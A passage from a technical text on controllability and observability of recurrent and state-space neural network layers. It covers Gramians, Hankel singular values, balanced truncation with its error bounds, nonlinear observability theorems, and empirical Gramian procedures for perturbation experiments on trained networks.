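as the time allowed grows. If $W_c$ has no inverse, the states outside its range are exactly those outside $\mathcal R$.

When the inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, the covariance of the hidden state converges to $W_c$. The variances of 18.5 and 1.3 in the earlier two-unit example are the diagonal entries of its controllability Gramian. Moving the state far in a direction with little variance therefore takes a lot of input energy. Kao and Hennequin write that activity in neural circuits almost never moves in such directions unless strong, specific inputs drive it there.

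Both sums converge if every eigenvalue of $A$ has absolute value below 1, in which case the layer is stable. Nobody needs to add infinitely many terms. Separating the term $k=0$ from each sum leaves the same sum with one extra factor of $A$ on each side, which gives the Lyapunov equations

$$W_c = A W_c A^\top + BB^\top, \qquad W_o = A^\top W_o A + C^\top C.$$

The equations for the Gramians are linear in their entries. If $A$ is diagonal with real entries $\lambda_i$, entry $(i,j)$ of $W_c$ is the same entry of $BB^\top$ divided by $1-\lambda_i\lambda_j$. For a general matrix, the computation needed to solve the equations grows with the cube of the number of state components. In *Approximation of Large-Scale Dynamical Systems*, Antoulas and Sorensen (2001) put the practical limit at a few hundred components. Faster computers have raised that limit, but the cubic growth remains. Nonlinear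 networks have no such equations, so researchers estimate their Gramians from runs of the network.

### Hankel singular values

Suppose a layer has two separate channels, each with its own input, output and single state component, which is multiplied by 0.9 at each step. Channel 1 has a write gain of 10 and a read gain of 0.01, and channel 2 has a write gain of 0.5 and a read gain of 4. The sum $1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots$ is 5.26, so each Gramian entry is a squared gain times 5.26. The last column shows channel 1 again with its state recorded in units 1,000 times as large.

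| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1, larger units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write gain | 10 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Read gain | 0.01 | 4 | 10 |
| Entry of $W_c$ (variance) | 526 | 1.32 | 0.00053 |
| Entry of $W_o$ | 0.00053 | 84.2 | 526 |
| Square root of their product | 0.53 | 10.5 | 0.53 |

In the original units, channel 1 has 400 times the variance of channel 2 and a far smaller entry in $W_o$. In the larger units, both rankings reverse and only the last row stays the same, although the layer still computes the same outputs from the same inputs.

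This holds for any change of coordinates. If $h = Tz$, the Gramians in the coordinates $z$ are $T^{-1}W_cT^{-\top}$ and $T^\top W_o T$, whose eigenvalues generally differ from those of $W_c$ and $W_o$. In their product, the inner factors cancel:

$$(T^{-1}W_cT^{-\top})(T^\top W_oT) = T^{-1}(W_cW_o)T.$$

The right-hand side has the same eigenvalues as $W_cW_o$. Their square roots, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n$, are the Hankel singular values. They depend only on the relation between inputs and outputs.

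The Hankel singular values also vary smoothly with the weights, unlike the dimensions of Kalman's subspaces. Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025) derive this in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* from a 1912 theorem by Hermann Weyl. The Hankel singular values are the eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix $(W_c^{1/2}W_oW_c^{1/2})^{1/2}$, so a weight update shifts each one by at most the largest absolute eigenvalue of the change in that matrix.

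In the example, channel 2 has 20 times the Hankel value of channel 1, but channel 1 holds 99.75% of the variance. An experimenter who ranked directions by variance would therefore keep channel 1 and discard channel 2, which produces nearly all of the output. The same problem occurs in fluid simulations, where the systems are far larger. Holmes, Lumley and colleagues (2012), in *Balanced proper orthogonal decomposition*, warn that for certain systems a reduced model can perform poorly even if its directions capture over 99% of the energy, which here means variance. In a thesis on fluid flow, Ilak found a case in which the directions with most of a disturbance's energy failed to reproduce how the disturbance developed, while a method that approximates balanced truncation reproduced it very well. The problem may also arise in brains. Kao and Hennequin cite recordings from two visual areas of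 the macaque in which a small subspace of activity in the first area predicted activity in the second. Other directions had little influence on the second area but accounted for a non-negligible share of the first area's variance.

### Balancing and truncation

Since coordinates can make a direction look strongly driven and weakly read, or the reverse, Moore chose the ones in which the two measures agree. In these balanced coordinates, both Gramians equal the diagonal matrix $\Sigma = \operatorname{diag}(\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n)$. According to Gugercin and Antoulas, in *A survey of model reduction by balanced truncation and some new results*, Mullis and Roberts had introduced the idea before Moore brought it into control theory. For a stable layer in which every direction is controllable and observable, Antoulas and Sorensen compute the coordinates as follows:

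1. Solve the Lyapunov equations for $W_c$ and $W_o$.
2. Factor the Gramians as $W_c = UU^\top$ and $W_o = LL^\top$.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition $U^\top L = Z\Sigma Y^\top$, where $Z$ and $Y$ have perpendicular columns of length 1. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ contains the Hankel singular values.
4. Set $h = Tz$ with $T = UZ\Sigma^{-1/2}$ and $T^{-1} = \Sigma^{-1/2}Y^\top L^\top$. These formulas invert only $\Sigma$, which avoids inverting $U$ or $L$ when they are close to singular.
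5. Write the layer's matrices in the coordinates $z$, and keep only the rows and columns that belong to the $r$ largest Hankel values.

Substituting $T$ into the transformed Gramians confirms that both become $\Sigma$. In the two-channel layer, balancing only rescales the units so that each channel's write gain equals its read gain. Both gains are then 0.32 for channel 1 and 1.41 for channel 2.

In balanced coordinates, bringing $z_i$ to 1 takes at least $1/\sigma_i$ in input energy, and the state then produces $\sigma_i$ in output energy, so the squared Hankel singular value $\sigma_i^2$ is the output energy per unit of input energy. If the inputs are independent with variance 1 and an experimenter ablates $z_i$ to zero once, the summed squared output change also averages $\sigma_i^2$, because the removed component has an average squared size of $\sigma_i$ and $W_o$ multiplies that by $\sigma_i$.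 For the two channels, $\sigma_i^2$ is 0.28 and 111.

Step 5 is the truncation, and its error has a simple bound. Write $\|x\|$ for the square root of the sum of all squared inputs, and likewise for the outputs. If $\hat y$ is the output of the smaller layer, then

$$\|y - \hat y\| \le 2(\sigma_{r+1} + \dots + \sigma_n)\,\|x\|$$

for every input sequence with finite $\|x\|$. The conditions are that the full layer is stable, that both layers start from zero, and that the cut does not separate equal Hankel values, so that $\sigma_r > \sigma_{r+1}$. If some directions are exactly uncontrollable or unobservable, the Kalman decomposition removes them first at no cost.

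Moore's paper predates the error bound. For continuous time, Reiter, Embree and Gugercin (2020), in *On the balanced truncation error bound and sign parameters from arrowhead realizations*, credit Pernebo and Silverman (1982) with proving that the truncated system stays stable, and Enns (1984) with the error bound. Al-Saggaf and Franklin extended the bound to discrete time in *An Error Bound for a Discrete Reduced Order Model* (1987). In *An improved error estimate for reduced-order models of discrete-time systems* (1990), Hinrichsen and Pritchard derived a discrete-time counterpart of the continuous-time result under weaker conditions.

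Sandberg, in *Model reduction of linear systems using extended balanced truncation*, gives a short proof of the error bound. Suppose the truncation drops a single Hankel value $\sigma$. Let $z_2$ be the dropped component in the full layer, let $p_2$ be the value predicted for it from the smaller layer's state and input, and let $s$ be the sum of $z_2\,p_2$ over all steps. The Lyapunov equation for $W_o$ gives $\|y-\hat y\|^2 \le 2\sigma s$, and the one for $W_c$ gives $s \le 2\sigma\|x\|^2$. Both inequalities require both layers to start from zero. Combining them gives the bound for one value, $\|y-\hat y\|^2 \le 4\sigma^2\|x\|^2$. Dropping further values one at a time and adding the errors gives the full sum.

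For the two-channel layer, dropping channel 1 gives an error bound of 1.05. The actual worst-case error is 1, which a long constant input approaches, since holding the input at 1 raises the channel's state toward 100 and its output toward 1. Dropping the channel with the lower variance would instead remove channel 2 and give a worst-case error of 20, as large as the whole layer's largest response.

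The bound is usually somewhat larger than the true error. Sandberg truncated a five-state system to one, two, three and four states, and the bound exceeded the true error by 34% to 43%. When one dropped Hankel singular value is much larger than the others combined, the bound is at most about twice the true error, because the error is never smaller than $\sigma_{r+1}$. Reiter and colleagues identify continuous-time systems with one input and one output for which the bound is exact. In their four-state example, the Hankel singular values are 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and keeping two states gives an error of exactly 0.22.

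Setting the discarded balanced coordinates $z_2$ to zero after every update, before the readout, produces exactly the outputs of the truncated layer. The error bound therefore also limits how much this continual ablation can change the layer's output. To perform it, the experimenter has to subtract $T_2z_2$ from the state, where $T_2$ contains the discarded columns of $T$. Projecting the state onto the directions perpendicular to the columns of $T_2$ generally changes the coordinates that the experimenter meant to keep.

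Instead of setting the discarded coordinates to zero, singular perturbation approximation sets them to the values at which they would settle given the rest of the state and the input. *Singular perturbation approximation of balanced systems* reports that this method has the same error bound as truncation, but tends to do better on slowly changing inputs and worse on fast ones. Truncation tends to err most on the slow signals that a long memory would carry.

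### Cutting a spectrum without a gap

Hankel singular values often fall steeply. In Sandberg's example, the second to fifth values are about 0.23, 0.036, 0.0022 and 0.00004, so almost any rule for choosing where to truncate would give a sensible result. The values of a trained layer may instead decline smoothly, with no clear border between the directions that matter and those that don't.

Chahlaoui (2010) notes in *A posteriori error bounds for discrete balanced truncation* that truncation becomes automatic once the user sets an error tolerance. The algorithm keeps the fewest directions for which twice the sum of the discarded Hankel singular values stays below that tolerance. Chahine and colleagues, who shrink state-space layers during training, instead keep the fewest directions whose Hankel singular values add up to at least a chosen fraction of the total.

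The rules can keep quite different numbers of directions. Suppose a layer has 40 directions with Hankel values 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, each 80% of the one before. Keeping 95% of the sum requires 14 directions and guarantees an error factor of at most 0.44. Lowering that bound to 0.1 requires 21. An experimenter who cares about the output should prefer the tolerance, because a share of the sum doesn't account for how much error the task can tolerate.

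Neither rule justifies calling direction 14 "used" and direction 15 "unused", since their Hankel values are close, at 0.055 and 0.044. The individual directions may not be well defined either. If two Hankel values are equal, any rotation within that pair of coordinates is also balanced, and if they are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the pair by a large angle. The subspace on either side of a wide gap in the Hankel values is much more stable. When the values decrease smoothly, reporting the bound as a function of $r$ is safer than interpreting single directions near the cut.

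### What a small Hankel value leaves open

A Hankel value is small if a direction is weakly driven, weakly read, or both. These cases differ under intervention. A third channel added to the example, also with decay 0.9 but with a write gain of 0.001 and a read gain of 100, would have a Hankel value of 0.53, the same as channel 1. Ablating either channel during an ordinary run has the same average effect on the output. However, adding 1 to channel 1 immediately changes the output by 0.01, while adding 1 to channel 3 changes it by 100.

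With inputs of variance 1, channel 3 has a standard deviation of 0.0023, so the added vector, which has size 1, lies more than 400 standard deviations from the channel's usual values. A perturbation of one standard deviation in either channel 1 or channel 3 changes the output by 0.23. A low Hankel value therefore supports the prediction that ablation and patching between ordinary runs will have little effect, but this prediction doesn't extend to perturbations whose size the experimenter chooses. For those, the relevant quantity is $\delta^\top W_o\delta$.

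Even the prediction about ablation depends on the inputs. $W_c$ is computed as if all input components were equally strong and independent from step to step, but the inputs to a trained layer may not be. If channel 2 receives inputs only 1% as large as those of channel 1, its effective Hankel value drops from 10.5 to 0.105, below that of channel 1. $W_c$ also leaves out biases, so mode 3 of the four-mode system has a Hankel value of zero even if, because of a bias, setting that mode to zero changes the output.

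The readout side has a similar limit, because $W_o$ measures changes in the layer's own output and weights all its components equally. If the next layer multiplies channel 1's output by 1,000, the channel's Hankel singular value from the first layer's input to its output after that multiplication is 526, fifty times that of channel 2. To measure effects on the model's output, an experimenter has to include the later layers in the readout, and most of those layers are nonlinear.

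## Exact results for nonlinear recurrent networks, 1977 to 1997 and after

Unlike in a linear layer, whether a perturbation $\delta$ can ever affect the output of a nonlinear network may depend on the state to which the experimenter adds it. Take two units that receive the same input, with their sum as the output:

$$a_t = \tanh(0.5\,a_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad b_t = \tanh(0.5\,b_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad y_t = a_t + b_t.$$

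Adding $(-2,2)$ to the state $(1,-1)$ swaps the two units' values. The units are interchangeable, so no present or future output changes, whatever inputs follow. Adding the same vector to $(0,0)$ doesn't change the current output, but if the next input is 1, the next output is 0.96 instead of 1.52. Without the tanh, adding the vector to either state would have no effect on present or future outputs.

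### Indistinguishable states

Control theorists therefore compare pairs of states. Two states are indistinguishable if every input sequence produces the same outputs from both, and a network is observable if no two different states are indistinguishable. Changing $h$ to $h+\delta$ leaves the output unchanged for every input sequence exactly when the two states are indistinguishable. In a linear layer, this happens exactly when $\delta$ lies in the unobservable subspace $\mathcal N$.

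Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020), in *Dimension reduction in recurrent networks by canonicalization*, shrink a network by dropping states that no past input sequence leads to and merging indistinguishable ones. For a linear layer, merging removes $\mathcal N$. For a nonlinear network, the reduced state space need not be a vector space. In the example, merging $(a,b)$ with $(b,a)$ folds the plane along its diagonal into a half-plane. However, a long input history makes the two units in the example equal, so the method drops $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, although an experimenter can create both by perturbation.

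In 1977, Robert Hermann and Arthur Krener published an observability test based on derivatives for continuous-time systems, and the idea carries over to a network that runs in steps. The gradients of each present and future output with respect to a state $h$, computed under many input sequences, form the rows of a matrix. If the matrix has rank $n$, the outputs distinguish $h$ from every other state close enough to it. In a linear layer, the rows are those of $C, CA, CA^2, \dots$, and the test reduces to Kalman's.

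The test is only local because gradients describe the outputs only near $h$. At $(1,-1)$, the gradient of the current output is $(1,1)$, and the gradient of the next output after an input of 1 is $(0.09, 0.39)$. These are not parallel, so the state passes the test, but it is indistinguishable from the more distant state $(-1,1)$. A state that fails the test may still be distinguishable from all others. At $(0,0)$ the units stay equal under every input, so every gradient is a multiple of $(1,1)$ and the rank is 1, but $(0,0)$ is distinguishable from every other state. *On the Number of Observation Nodes in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sun, Ching and Akutsu, 2026) describes the condition as sufficient for local weak observability. The condition is also hard to apply. *Realization theory of recurrent neural networks and rational systems* (Defourneau and Petreczky, 2019) calls such rank conditions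 "not computationally effective", because general analytic functions have no finite representation that an algorithm could work on.

### The theorem for a fixed activation function

Albertini and Sontag (1992), in *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, obtained an exact and global condition by restricting the class of networks. Every unit has the same activation function $\sigma$, and the network is

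$$h_t = \sigma(Ah_{t-1} + Bx_t), \qquad y_t = Ch_t.$$

The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The activation function has the independence property. Take any nonzero slopes $b_1, \dots, b_l$, no two of them equal or opposite, and any offsets $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_l$. Then the functions $1, \sigma(b_1\xi+\beta_1), \dots, \sigma(b_l\xi+\beta_l)$ of $\xi$ are linearly independent. Tanh and arctan have this property. The identity doesn't, and neither does the ReLU function $\max(\xi,0)$, since $\max(2\xi,0) = 2\max(\xi,0)$.
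- No row of $B$ is zero, and no two rows are equal or opposite. The inputs can take any real values.

The opening example violates the second assumption because both units have input weight 1.

To see how the assumptions work, suppose that $h$ and $h'$ are indistinguishable. Then for every output $i$ and every input $x$,

$$\sum_j C_{ij}\,\sigma\big((Ah)_j + B_jx\big) = \sum_j C_{ij}\,\sigma\big((Ah')_j + B_jx\big).$$

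Each unit's response to $x$ has a different steepness, so by the independence property the other units' responses cannot cancel a difference in one of them. Every unit with a nonzero output weight must therefore receive the same recurrent input from both states, $(Ah)_j = (Ah')_j$. Repeating the argument at each later time step extends this equality to every unit that feeds those units, then to every unit that feeds them, and so on.

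The only units that can receive different recurrent inputs are those with no route of nonzero weights to the readout. They span a coordinate subspace $V$, meaning a subspace spanned by whole units. It is the largest coordinate subspace that lies in the kernel of $C$ and that $A$ maps into itself. The theorem states that $h$ and $h'$ are indistinguishable exactly when

$$C(h-h') = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad A(h-h') \in V.$$

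The network is therefore observable exactly when $V$ contains only zero and no nonzero vector lies in the kernels of both $A$ and $C$.

Under these assumptions, whether two states $h$ and $h'$ produce the same outputs depends only on $h-h'$, so the directions that don't affect the output again form a subspace that is the same at every state. This subspace lies inside the linear layer's $\mathcal N$, because if $A\delta$ is in $V$, then so are $A^2\delta, A^3\delta$ and so on, and $C$ sends them all to zero. Replacing the linear update with a tanh update that uses the same matrices can therefore remove unobservable directions but cannot add any.

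The two kernels can still overlap substantially. A network with 100 units, one output and a recurrent matrix of rank 2 has at least 97 hidden-state dimensions that do not affect the readout and are erased by the next update. These dimensions need not correspond to individual units.

### Unobservable when linear, observable with tanh

Changing the second unit's input weight from 1 to 2 makes the opening example satisfy the assumptions:

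$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the linear layer with these matrices, $\delta = (1,-1)$ is unobservable, because $CA^k\delta = 0.5^k(1-1) = 0$ for every $k$. Both units have nonzero output weights, so $V$ contains only zero. Since $A$ is also invertible, the network with tanh is observable.

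A calculation from the state $(0,0)$ confirms this. Adding $\delta$ leaves the current output at 0. If the next input is 1, the perturbation raises the first unit's argument from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the second unit's from 2 to 1.5. The tanh curve is steeper at 1 than at 2, so the first unit's activation rises by 0.144 while the second's falls by 0.059, and the output rises from 1.726 to 1.810. If every later input is instead zero, the units keep opposite values and the output stays at zero, as it does without the perturbation.

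The choice of coordinates does not affect what a linear layer computes, but it matters once the units are nonlinear. Suppose the four-mode layer and its mixed version, which each have two unobservable directions, get tanh units with input weights 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the unmixed network, units 2 and 4 still have no route to the readout, so they stay unobservable. In the mixed network, units 3 and 4 feed units 1 and 2 with weight 0.1, and the recurrent matrix is invertible, so no unobservable direction remains. *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (Albertini and Sontag, 1993) proves a related result for continuous-time networks, that under weak conditions the relation between inputs and outputs determines the weights. Tanh units can still be renumbered or have their signs reversed, while a linear layer allows any change of coordinates.

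Albertini and Dai Pra (1996), in *Recurrent neural networks coupled with linear systems*, extended the theorem to networks in which some units are linear, and gave an algorithm for finding all pairs of indistinguishable states. Their condition combines a coordinate subspace $V$ of the nonlinear part with a subspace $W$ of the linear part, which need not be a coordinate subspace. The weights from the nonlinear part to the linear part must map $V$ into $W$, and the weights from the linear part to the nonlinear part must map $W$ into $V$. For a network of $n$ units, $k$ of them nonlinear, the algorithm finishes after at most $(n-k+1)k$ rounds.

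Albertini and Dai Pra show that if the linear and nonlinear parts of a network do not interact and their outputs are added, the network is observable exactly when each part is. This equivalence can fail when both parts are linear, as the linear version of the opening example shows.

### Controllability in continuous time

Nonlinearity can also enlarge the set of states that inputs can reach. Sontag and Sussmann (1997), in *Complete Controllability of Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that under a generic condition on $B$, the network $\dot h = \tanh(Ah+Bx)$ is controllable for every matrix $A$, meaning that inputs can bring it from any state to any other.

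The case $A=0$ with input weights 1 and 2 shows how. In a linear system, the second unit always moves twice as fast as the first, so a state that starts at zero stays on the line $h_2 = 2h_1$. With tanh, the ratio of the speeds depends on the input. Holding the input at 3 for one unit of time moves the state from zero to about $(1,1)$. Then holding it at −0.5 for 2.15 units of time brings the first unit back to about zero but takes the second to −0.64. Alternating strong and weak inputs in this way can move either unit alone. With equal input weights the units would move together, so some condition on $B$ is necessary.

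Sontag and Qiao (1999), in *Further results on controllability of recurrent neural networks*, extended the theorem to networks in which the input enters as an added term and settled the two-dimensional cases that the earlier assumptions left out. Tamekue, Chen and Ching (2024), in *On the control of recurrent neural networks using constant inputs*, studied constant and piecewise constant inputs, with electrical brain stimulation as the application.

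The 1997 theorem does not apply directly to the discrete update $h_t = \tanh(Ah_{t-1}+Bx_t)$, which keeps every unit strictly between −1 and 1. A perturbation that sets a unit to 1.5 creates a state that no input can produce.

### Gated networks, state-space models and ReLU

Defourneau and Petreczky avoid the assumption on $B$ by turning a continuous-time network into a polynomial system. For every unit $j$ and every possible input value $\alpha$, they introduce a variable $v_{j,\alpha} = \tanh((Ah+B\alpha)_j)$. The derivative of tanh is $1-\tanh^2$, so while the input is $\beta$,

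$$\dot v_{j,\alpha} = (1-v_{j,\alpha}^2)\sum_l A_{jl}\,v_{l,\beta}.$$

Computer algebra can test the observability of such a system. If the system passes and $A$ is invertible, the original network is observable too, although one of the tests guarantees this only locally. The number of variables grows with the number of possible inputs, so a network with 100 units and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 5 million variables, far too many for computer algebra.

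Gonzalez, Defourneau and colleagues (2022), in *Realization Theory Of Recurrent Neural ODEs Using Polynomial System Embeddings*, extend the method to a continuous-time version of the LSTM and give conditions that are sufficient for the state to be as small as possible. They present their results as first steps.

Hasani, Amini and colleagues had earlier tried to apply the Albertini–Sontag theorem to ordinary LSTMs in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018). They argue that with all gates shut down, the LSTM behaves much like a plain recurrent network, so the theorem applies. This argument does not hold when the forget gate is active, because the gate multiplies the old memory cell by a factor that depends on the state and the input, so the update no longer has the form $\sigma(Ah+Bx)$. The GRU's update gate causes the same difficulty.

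Hasani and colleagues also treat the theorem's two conditions as equivalent, but neither implies the other. With $A = 0.5I$ and $C = (1,0)$, the kernels of $A$ and $C$ share only the zero vector, but the second unit never reaches the readout. With $A = 0$ and $C = (1,1)$, every unit reaches the readout, but $(1,-1)$ lies in both kernels. The simpler criterion they derive, that the recurrent matrix is invertible and $C$ has no zero column, is still sufficient under the theorem's assumptions.

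One study found no analytical way to define the observable region, so it isolated individual cells from trained LSTMs, fed them step and sine inputs, and ranked them by the size of their responses. In networks for handwritten digits and carbon dioxide levels, ablating cells with larger responses reduced performance more. The ranking measures the size of an effect, which the observability theorem does not address, and it leaves out the connections between cells.

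Theoretical work in 2025 looked for ways to enforce observability while training neural state-space models, including Mamba. Part of this work uses the Vandermonde matrix, whose rows contain successive powers of the same numbers. If $A$ is diagonal with entries $\lambda_i$ and the layer has one output, the observability matrix is a Vandermonde matrix with its columns multiplied by the entries of $C$. It is invertible exactly when the eigenvalues are distinct and no entry of $C$ is zero, which is Gilbert's condition for observability. With eigenvalues 0.90 and 0.91 and both entries of $C$ equal to 1, the determinant is only 0.01, so the layer is observable but its two modes are hard to tell apart from the output.

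ReLU networks can lose information that tanh networks keep, because a ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative argument. Sun and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network of $n$ units runs without inputs and can start from any real state, an observer must see at least $n/2$ units to determine that state. The proof takes a few steps:

1. Suppose the observer sees $m < n/2$ units. Fix their values, which leaves $n-m > n/2$ values free.
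2. Move the free values very far in some direction, and then equally far in the opposite direction. Any unit whose argument depends on the free values is active at only one of these two extremes, so at one of them at most $n/2$ such units are active.
3. Keeping the active units' arguments constant imposes at most $n/2$ linear equations on more than $n/2$ free values, so some nonzero change satisfies them all.
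4. If this change is small enough, the inactive units stay inactive. The next state is then the same with or without the change, and so is every later output.

If an observer sees 4 of 10 units, at most 5 equations constrain 6 free values. Sun and colleagues also construct networks in which observing $n/2$ units is enough, so the bound cannot be improved in general. If all states, weights and biases are nonnegative, no unit ever switches off, so Kalman's rank test applies and observing one unit can be enough.

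The theorem comes from a single preprint, but its proof is short and easy to check. The theorem guarantees a lost direction at some states but not all, and those states may have negative entries, which a ReLU update never produces. It also doesn't cover networks with inputs, since another input might activate the units that were off.

### Using the theorems in an experiment

One half of the Albertini–Sontag theorem applies to any activation function that acts on each unit separately. If a unit has no path of nonzero weights to the readout, no intervention on it can affect the output. In a pruned or sparse network, searching backwards from the readout finds all such units without running the network. A densely connected tanh network usually has none. If a network has no such units, meets the theorem's assumptions, and the kernels of $A$ and $C$ share only the zero vector, then every change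 to the state will affect the output under some input sequence. An experimenter who sees no effect in that case did not try such a sequence, stopped watching too early or could not detect a change that small.

Even in an observable network, a change to the state can have very little effect on the output. If the second input weight in the opening example is 1.001 instead of 1, the network is observable, but swapping the values in the state $(1,-1)$ changes the next output by only 0.0006 after an input of 1. Rounding can remove the difference. In the observable network with input weights 1 and 2, adding $(1,-1)$ to the state $(0,0)$ before an input of 10 changes the output by about $3\times10^{-9}$ in exact arithmetic. Single-precision arithmetic rounds both units to exactly 1 with or without the addition, so the two runs are identical from then on.

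## Estimating the subspaces from perturbations and gradients, 1999 to 2026

The Albertini–Sontag theorem does not give the size of an effect, and the Lyapunov equations that yield a linear layer's Gramians do not apply to networks with tanh units or gates. Control theorists had the same problem with nonlinear physical systems. As Himpe explains in *emgr* (2016), computing the exact nonlinear counterparts of the Gramians requires solving partial differential equations, which is infeasible for large systems. Linearizing the system at a steady state is easier but can miss how it behaves before it settles.

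In papers of 1999 and 2002, Lall, Marsden and Glavaski proposed disturbing the running system in a controlled way, recording the responses, and averaging them into a matrix. Control theorists call such matrices empirical Gramians. Himpe's emgr software computes them, and the formulas below are discrete-time versions of his definitions.

### Empirical Gramians

To estimate $W_c$, the experimenter adds a pulse to one component of the input at a single step and records how far the state departs from a reference. With $M$ input components and pulse sizes $c_1, \dots, c_K$,

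$$\widehat W_c = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{c_k^2}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(h_t^{km}-\bar h_t\big)\big(h_t^{km}-\bar h_t\big)^\top,$$

where $h_t^{km}$ is the state $t$ steps after a pulse of size $c_k$ in component $m$, and $\bar h_t$ is the reference. To estimate $W_o$, the experimenter perturbs one unit of the state at a time and records the output. With perturbation sizes $d_1, \dots, d_L$,

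$$(\widehat W_o)_{ij} = \frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{d_l^2}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(y_t^{li}-\bar y_t\big)^\top\big(y_t^{lj}-\bar y_t\big),$$

where $y_t^{li}$ is the output $t$ steps after adding $d_l$ to unit $i$.

In a stable linear layer, a pulse of size $c_k$ changes the state $t$ steps later by $c_k A^t b_m$, where $b_m$ is column $m$ of $B$. Dividing by $c_k^2$ removes the effect of the pulse size, and the sum approaches $W_c$ for large $T$. The second formula likewise gives $W_o$. *Comparing (Empirical-Gramian-Based) Model Order Reduction Algorithms* (2020) notes that the empirical and classical Gramians agree for linear systems up to numerical error. An experimenter can therefore test new code on a linear layer first. For the mixed four-mode layer, the four entries of $\widehat W_o$ for units 1 and 2 should all be close to 3.16.

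The estimate can depend strongly on the reference subtracted from each run. The original method subtracts the run's average over time, while a related version subtracts a steady state. For a single linear unit that decays by 0.9 per step, the exact Gramian entry is 5.26. Twenty steps give 5.19 after subtracting the steady state but only 1.33 after subtracting the time average, because the average over a short run includes much of the response. A network that reads text has no steady state, so the natural reference is an unperturbed copy of the network running on the same inputs.

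Another difficulty with input pulses in language models is that adding a small pulse to a token's input vector usually produces a vector that represents no token. Experimenters can avoid this by replacing one token with another and recording the resulting difference in the state, but then they no longer control the size of the pulse.

### A procedure for a trained network

1. Run the network on ordinary sequences. Save the hidden state at a few hundred steps, from different sequences, along with the inputs that follow each one.
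2. Choose the output, either one layer's or the whole model's, and its scale. A language model turns a list of scores, called logits, into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so subtract the mean logit first.
3. Choose directions and sizes. Single units are the simplest directions. Sensible sizes are fractions of the state's standard deviation along each direction, such as 0.1 and 1.
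4. From each saved state, run three copies on the same later inputs: one unperturbed, one with the perturbation added, and one with it subtracted. If the model normally generates its own next token, feed all copies the same tokens.
5. Record the output differences at every step of the observation horizon (a later section discusses its length).
6. Assemble $\widehat W_o$ for each saved state and average the results. Estimate $W_c$ with input pulses or from the covariance of the states.
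7. Balance the two matrices as in the linear case. Then remove the discarded coordinates at every step on new sequences, for several ranks $r$, and choose the smallest $r$ whose effect on the output is acceptable. The error bound for linear layers does not apply here, so this test has to take its place.

The later inputs belong in step 1 because the result can depend on them. Take the observable tanh network of the previous section, with input weights 1 and 2, at the state $(0,0)$. As that section showed, the direction $(1,-1)$ has no effect if all later inputs are zero. With one input of 1 followed by zeros, small perturbations give

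$$\widehat W_o \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.055 & 1.009\\ 1.009 & 1.002\end{pmatrix}.$$

The direction $(1,-1)$ now scores 0.038, compared with 4.07 for $(1,1)$. By default, emgr holds the input at zero while it perturbs the state, so users who want realistic later inputs must supply them.

### Checking linearity, stability and chance

A linear response reverses when the perturbation is reversed and halves when it is halved. The next table shows how the response of one unit with the update $\tanh(0.5h+1)$, perturbed from $h=0$, is not linear. The exact derivative at $h=0$ is 0.210, and its square is 0.044.

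| Size of perturbation | Response per unit of size, added | Response per unit of size, subtracted | Mean of the two squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.218 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 0.144 | 0.299 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.381 | 0.078 |

At size 2, the two directions differ almost fourfold, and the mean square overestimates the local effect by 76%. emgr averages over both signs by default and can also average over several sizes. This averaging hides such differences, so it is better to keep the separate responses until after the check.

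Reversing the perturbation and halving it can each miss a failure. A ReLU unit whose argument is exactly zero passes the halving test but fails the reversal test, because it responds in only one direction. A tanh unit at zero with zero input passes the reversal test for perturbations of every size but fails the halving test when the perturbation is large.

Neither test shows that the effect of perturbing several units is the sum of their separate effects. If the output is the product of two units that are both at zero, perturbing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, but perturbing both changes it. Gated networks contain many such products. *A Unified Software Framework for Empirical Gramians* (2013) states that its basic sets of perturbations may not reflect all of a system's dynamics, especially when states and parameters are interrelated. The remedy is to perturb the state along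 the directions for which $\widehat W_o$ predicts almost no effect.

To check stability, the experimenter estimates the subspace from two separate halves of the sequences and compares the two estimates by their principal angles. Let the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the two $r$-dimensional subspaces. The singular values of $Q_1^\top Q_2$ are the cosines of the principal angles, so they are all 1 if the subspaces coincide and all 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular. Two random subspaces also overlap, with a mean squared cosine of $r/n$ in a state with $n$ components, so a value of 0.5 is no evidence of agreement when $r = 50$ and $n = 100$. If one angle is large and all others are near zero, the cut often falls between two nearly equal values, and a slightly different $r$ may give a stable subspace.

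Comparing a chosen direction with random ones shows whether it is unusual. Pemberton, Chadderton and Costa (2024), in *Cerebellar-driven cortical dynamics can enable task acquisition, switching and consolidation*, made this comparison in a trained tanh network that models the cortex and receives feedback from a second network, which models the cerebellum. The cortical network had to remember which of two cues it had received. To estimate how strongly the recurrent weights amplify the feedback, they simulated 500 runs with noise, discarded the first five steps, and computed the covariance $\Sigma$ of the states. They then calculated the variance $v^\top\Sigma v$ along the direction $v$ in which the feedback pushes the state, did the same for 100 random directions, and divided each result by the largest possible value. Training the feedback weights increased the variance along the feedback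 direction.

Random directions are a weak baseline when a few directions hold most of the variance. In a network of 100 units, a random direction holds 1% of the variance on average, and almost any direction taken from real activity holds more. Drawing the baseline directions from the distribution of hidden states makes the comparison stricter.

### Covariances, Jacobians and input–output data

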